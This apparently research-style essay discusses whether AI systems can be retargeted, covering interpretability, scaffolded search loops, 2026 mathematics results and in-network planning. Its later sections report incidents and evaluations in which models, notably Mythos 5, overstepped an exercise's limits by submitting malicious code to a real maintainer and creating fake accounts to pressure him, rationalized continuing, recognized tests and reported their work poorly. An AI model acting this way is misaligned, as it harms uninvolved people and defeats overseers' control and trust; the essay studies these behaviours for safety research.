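Editing a network's internal activity can change what the network does without giving it the intended goal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MANIPSCOPE*, found an example while testing, entirely in simulation, whether robot-control models follow instructions. They set up the same scene several times and named a different object as the target each time. Ten models followed all the instructions for a scene in only 3.9% of cases. Choosing an object at random each time would have achieved 16%, and an agent based on GPT-6 achieved 88%. In 68% of cases, the models moved the same object whatever the instruction was.

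Nine of the ten models could complete most of the related training tasks, so the models generally had the necessary skills. In three training tasks that Li and colleagues checked, the object the models preferred was the one the robot handles first in the training examples. This resembles goal misgeneralization, because the models are good at picking up blocks but have learned the wrong rule for choosing one.

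One of these models, Motus, predicts a video of what will happen as well as the robot's movements. Li and colleagues ran it with one instruction and replaced its internal representation of the future with the one from a run with a different instruction. The predicted movements changed, but they shifted towards the other run's target by an average of only 0.56 millimetres, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 1.30. The experiment therefore found no clear transfer of the goal. Li and colleagues didn't have the robot carry out the altered movements, so the experiment doesn't show which object it would have picked up.

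I suspect there was usually no different goal to transfer. In a separate test with red and blue objects, Motus followed both instructions in only 1 of 40 pairs of runs, and in the internal experiment only two of the readable comparisons predicted different targets. If both runs are heading for the red block, copying activity from one to the other can't send the robot to the blue one. Before trying to transfer a goal, researchers should check that the two runs are pursuing different goals.

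Choosing the target outside the network worked better. For one model, Li and colleagues had a separate AI agent select the object and left the model to pick it up. In three scenes with ten starting arrangements each, the combined system followed every instruction in 7, 6 and 3 arrangements respectively, while the model alone never did. The model could therefore use its skills on several targets, even though instructions hardly affected which target it chose on its own.

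### Whether interpretability is good enough

Wentworth's proposal depends on interpretability tools, and current ones work best on concepts that researchers already have in mind. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Anthropic dealt with Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to tell when it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between the model's activity when it was told it was in a test and when it was told it was talking to a real user. Subtracting that difference seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test. This is useful, but it changes what the model believes about its situation, much like making the maze network miss the cheese.

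Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that such simple methods were better at detecting or changing a known concept than *sparse autoencoders*, a more elaborate tool that splits a network's activity into many components. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. The team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges its methods by whether they help with specific safety problems.

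Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss bad behaviour. Another is that AI systems have already misbehaved in ways that people need to investigate, including by attacking real computer systems.

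The team has struggled to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The tools are still improving. For example, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports preliminary results from a method that more reliably reveals the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning.

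Some researchers still think a network can be fully understood. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that pursuing this goal is still viable, citing progress in finding simpler circuits that accurately describe what a network does. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them could widen as models grow.

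Interpretability isn't currently good enough for Wentworth's proposal. A monitor can be useful even if it sometimes misses a bad plan, because developers can combine it with other safeguards. Retargeting has to be much more accurate, because an edit to the wrong representation may do nothing, or may change the system's behaviour in a way that looks right only in the cases developers tested.

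## Deployed reasoning models and agents given goals in words

Anyone can give a language model a new task by typing a sentence, whereas researchers struggle to change a goal inside a network. Only the text that the model reads, the *prompt*, changes, while the weights stay the same. The prompt does the same job as the destination in the route planner, but it can also set a standard that would be hard to write as a formula. When Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the prompts included the reminder that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" (Willison, 2026). A planner like FF could not use that standard until somebody defined "low hanging fruit".

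Developers can also set the target with a program that scores the model's output. The scaffold matters too, because it controls what the model works on next, which tools it can use and when it stops.

### One loop with two scorers

Suppose a laboratory machine runs three jobs, one at a time. Job A takes 5 minutes and is due by minute 5, B takes 1 minute and is due by minute 10, and C takes 3 minutes and is due by minute 9. The scheduling program runs them in the order they arrived, which is C, A, B. A scaffold sends this program to a language model, asks for a better one, runs the new program and has a scorer rate it. The scaffold keeps the better program and sends it back to the model with the scores so far.

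| Scheduling rule | Order | Average finishing time | Total minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | C, A, B | 6.67 | 3 |
| Longest first | A, C, B | 7.33 | 0 |
| Shortest first | B, C, A | 4.67 | 4 |

If the scorer measures the average finishing time, a lower score is better. The model starts by proposing to run the longest job first, which raises the average from 6.67 to 7.33, so the scaffold discards the proposal. After receiving that score, the model proposes running the shortest job first. This reduces the average to 4.67, the lowest of the six possible orders.

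If only the scorer changes, and the new one counts minutes late, the same first proposal cuts the lateness from 3 minutes to 0. The scaffold keeps it, and no other program can score better. Shortest first would score worse than the program the loop started with.

"Longest first" works here only because the longest job happens to be due first. "Earliest deadline first" is a much better rule, but it gives the same order here, so a scorer that tests only one day rates the two equally. Although swapping scorers is easy, writing one that rewards the right thing can take a lot of care.

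AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, runs this kind of loop on real programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe an automated pipeline of language models that improves an algorithm by changing its code directly. In the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents, one round of such a loop has roughly this form:

```
Vary(P)  →  new candidate x  →  calculate f(x)  →  update P
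```

P is the collection of programs found so far, and f is the scorer. In older evolutionary programs, Vary was a hand-written rule, such as flipping random bits. In AlphaEvolve and its 2023 forerunner, FunSearch, it is a language model.

Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says that the user supplies f and a working program to be improved. The same system can therefore work on very different problems. Google Cloud suggests reducing delays in a data centre, making a protein more stable, and planning routes for delivery vehicles. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system was tried on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, matching the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improving on it in about 20%.

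The whole loop is an optimizer under the 2019 definition. It searches a space of programs for ones that score well on f, which is an explicit part of the system. It is also retargetable, because the user can change f and leave the rest alone. This doesn't show whether the language model inside the loop is an optimizer, since a rule that flips random bits could replace it, though the loop would be much less efficient.

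Shah's objection about proposals still applies, because a new scorer can't help with a problem for which the model never proposes anything useful. The delivery robot only ever proposed trips through the hall, so a new scoring rule helped it little. A language model is less limited because its training text covers many kinds of problem and its prompt can describe the new goal, so its proposals change along with the scorer.

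### What the 2026 mathematics results show

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is some of the best evidence that one model can accept many new goals. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%, and withdrew three a day later over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported.

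The number of attempts is useful to know. An earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reported results from one internal model in fields as different as group theory, lattice cryptography and quantum complexity. But Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

Because these problems were open, the model could not have memorized published solutions. It seems unlikely that each problem needed its own specially built system. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an earlier proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics or tailored to search through proof strategies.

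The goals were still all similar, since each was to produce mathematical results that somebody could check. Success on hundreds of such problems is weaker evidence about goals like running a school, where progress is hard to measure. The model worked on every problem but succeeded on only 9% of them. Wentworth's definition requires a plan that solves the problem or scores well, but it doesn't specify how often, so it's unclear whether a 9% success rate is enough.

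People sometimes give a model more than the goal. OpenAI released the prompt behind one successful proof, and Scientific American noted that it contained some of the quirky tricks engineers use to get better work out of chatbots. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* mentions manual interaction with the models during attempts at ten research problems in February 2026. OpenAI thought at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct. The October release is better evidence on this point because most problems got only one prompt.

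The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 involved much more work on a single goal. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked for 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. These totals don't show whether the agents explored thousands of approaches and dropped nearly all of them or divided up the details of one approach.

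A dispute over credit makes this harder to settle. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started with a promising method, they had far less to search through than if they had to find one.

Even when a model finds a proof without help, the proof reveals little about how the model found it. Scientific American described one AI proof as combining methods that people had already tried and getting a bit more out of them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland guessed that more supposedly hard problems would turn out to have easy solutions of this kind. A model could find such a proof by searching through hundreds of combinations or by recognizing almost at once which methods fit, and the finished proof would be the same.

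### Where the search happens

In AlphaEvolve, at least part of the search is in the scaffold. Anyone with access to the logs can count the candidate programs and see why the scaffold rejected each one. An experimenter could also turn off the search loop, ask the model for a single program, and measure how much worse that program performs.

Reasoning models can also search in writing, by considering an option, finding a problem with it and going back to try another. In one simulated test, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was looking for a way into a computer network. It wrote in its reasoning that the network blocked outgoing mail, concluded "Email path fully dead", and noted that a captcha stopped it from creating an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. It then decided to give up on the plan unless a new opportunity appeared. This reasoning has the main features of a search: several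 options, a criterion and rejections.

However, written reasoning may omit or misdescribe what the network computes, so researchers also intervene on the network's internal activity. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Jake Ward and colleagues studied *backtracking*, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. They found a direction in the internal activity of a language model that had not yet learned to reason at length. Pushing a reasoning model's activity along this direction made it backtrack more, but doing the same to the original model did not make it backtrack. Training for reasoning had apparently given an existing representation a new use. The study identifies a trigger for backtracking but does not show how the model decides which option to try next.

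Some planning happens before the model writes anything. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a representation of "green", it wrote a line ending in "green".

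The same intervention had no effect at other positions, so the model seems to select the ending at the line break. The result is a small case of successful retargeting, because the model wrote different words earlier in the line to lead up to the new ending. It is weaker evidence of search, since the model had at least two candidate endings available but might have picked the more active one without working out what either line would look like.

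*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of similar planning across a range of other language models. It tested 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters by changing their internal activity at particular points. The tests covered rhymes and questions with a one-word answer. A model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" before it, so the planned noun should affect the earlier word.

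Language models don't always plan this way, though. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jatin Nainani and colleagues found that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model improvised its rhymes, and that on programming tasks it switched between planning and improvising.

These plans are also short. A rhyme plan extends to the end of one line, and the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word only slightly ahead. The grid-world probes mentioned earlier were meant to read ten moves at once but did poorly on long sequences. A model writing a proof of many pages therefore probably relies on written reasoning or a scaffold to keep track of the plan, but nobody has shown how much of the planning happens there and how much happens inside the network.

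### Whether control from outside settles the matter

Shah had complained that search is inefficient. After OpenAI introduced its o-series, another commenter called that complaint ironic in retrospect, because these models improve by doing much more computation for each answer.

When Shah stood by his statement, the commenter argued that the o-series seems to work by proposing and discarding solutions, and that the part which judges them is easy to swap. That part might be the model's own judgement, based on a target in the prompt, or an external theorem prover. If much of future systems' ability came from this process, people could redirect all of that ability by changing one compact part.

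Shah accepted this for near-future systems and added that it was already true of any chatbot. If it remained true all the way to superintelligence, AI systems would never have started scheming or exploiting systematic mistakes in how people supervise them, and he would summarize the result as "it turns out alignment wasn't a problem". He considers this plausible, but when he discusses whether a plan such as retargeting an internal search would work, he assumes there is a problem for the plan to solve. The commenter thought the two had moved away from their main disagreement and ended the discussion.

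Shah's conclusion depends on what it means for a system to be retargetable. If changing the prompt changed everything the system was trying to do, misaligned goals would indeed be a much smaller problem, though people could still choose bad goals or write bad scorers. But "retargetable" could also mean only that the system competently pursues whatever task the prompt describes. Such a system could also pursue something else, or ignore the limits that came with the task.

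The commenter's point also applies only to some goals, because a scorer can redirect a system only towards things it can score. Another participant expected this kind of search to work well where answers are easy to check and training data are easy to get, as in mathematics and programming. The mathematics results fit that expectation. For goals outside those fields, people would have to rely more on the model's interpretation of the prompt.

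### Goals that take hold without their limits

An incident in July 2026 bears on how far a stated goal governs what an agent does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person running the project to accept it.

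Mythos 5 was still pursuing the goal it had been given. It was trying to reach the flag through the maintainer's software, but it disregarded the boundary of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not instructed the models to avoid the internet, so part of the boundary was unstated. Most goals have unstated limits. For example, the baker needs to get cocoa powder without sacrificing the eggs.

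In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. They stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work, which it relies on when the full record gets too long. The edits added up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

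Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. The model stopped in 22 of the 25 runs. The explicit instruction changed its behaviour far more than facts about who would get hurt. This is evidence that people can redirect such a model in words, though not reliably. They note that such instructions would more often appear in the prompt itself, where they might have worked better.

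Since the attack was already under way in these replays, the model might only have been carrying on with whatever it was doing. A larger set of tests makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. It used 100 simulated scenarios, each with a stated target and a history of failed attempts, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. The researchers also read the models' reasoning to see why they held back in the other runs:

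| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
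| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different stated reasons. If those reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack once the obstacles are gone, so its clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

OpenAI found a similar weakness in GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled its planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without asking for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorized scope and one about reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These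 accounts give no detail about the tests, so we can't tell from them why the model overreached. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the overreach as happening in pursuit of a task, which suggests that the model had adopted the task as its goal.

### Following a given goal and having no other

An agent that does what its prompt asks may have no other goal, or it may have a general tendency to finish tasks, which any prompt can trigger. It may instead have a hidden goal and follow instructions because that is useful for now, in which case the prompt supplies only a subgoal, not what Wentworth calls the outermost call. All three agents could behave alike in ordinary use.

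A tendency to finish tasks explains the incident better than a hidden goal does. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of this, although many real programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets the model complete tasks, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

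To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need situations in which the given goal conflicts with the suspected one. For instance, they could wait until an agent has nearly finished a task and then tell it to stop. An agent with no goal beyond its instructions should stop, while one with a strong tendency to finish might find a reason to continue. A model with a hidden goal is harder to detect, because it could stop whenever it recognized a test.

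Models already often recognize tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from models recognizing the test.
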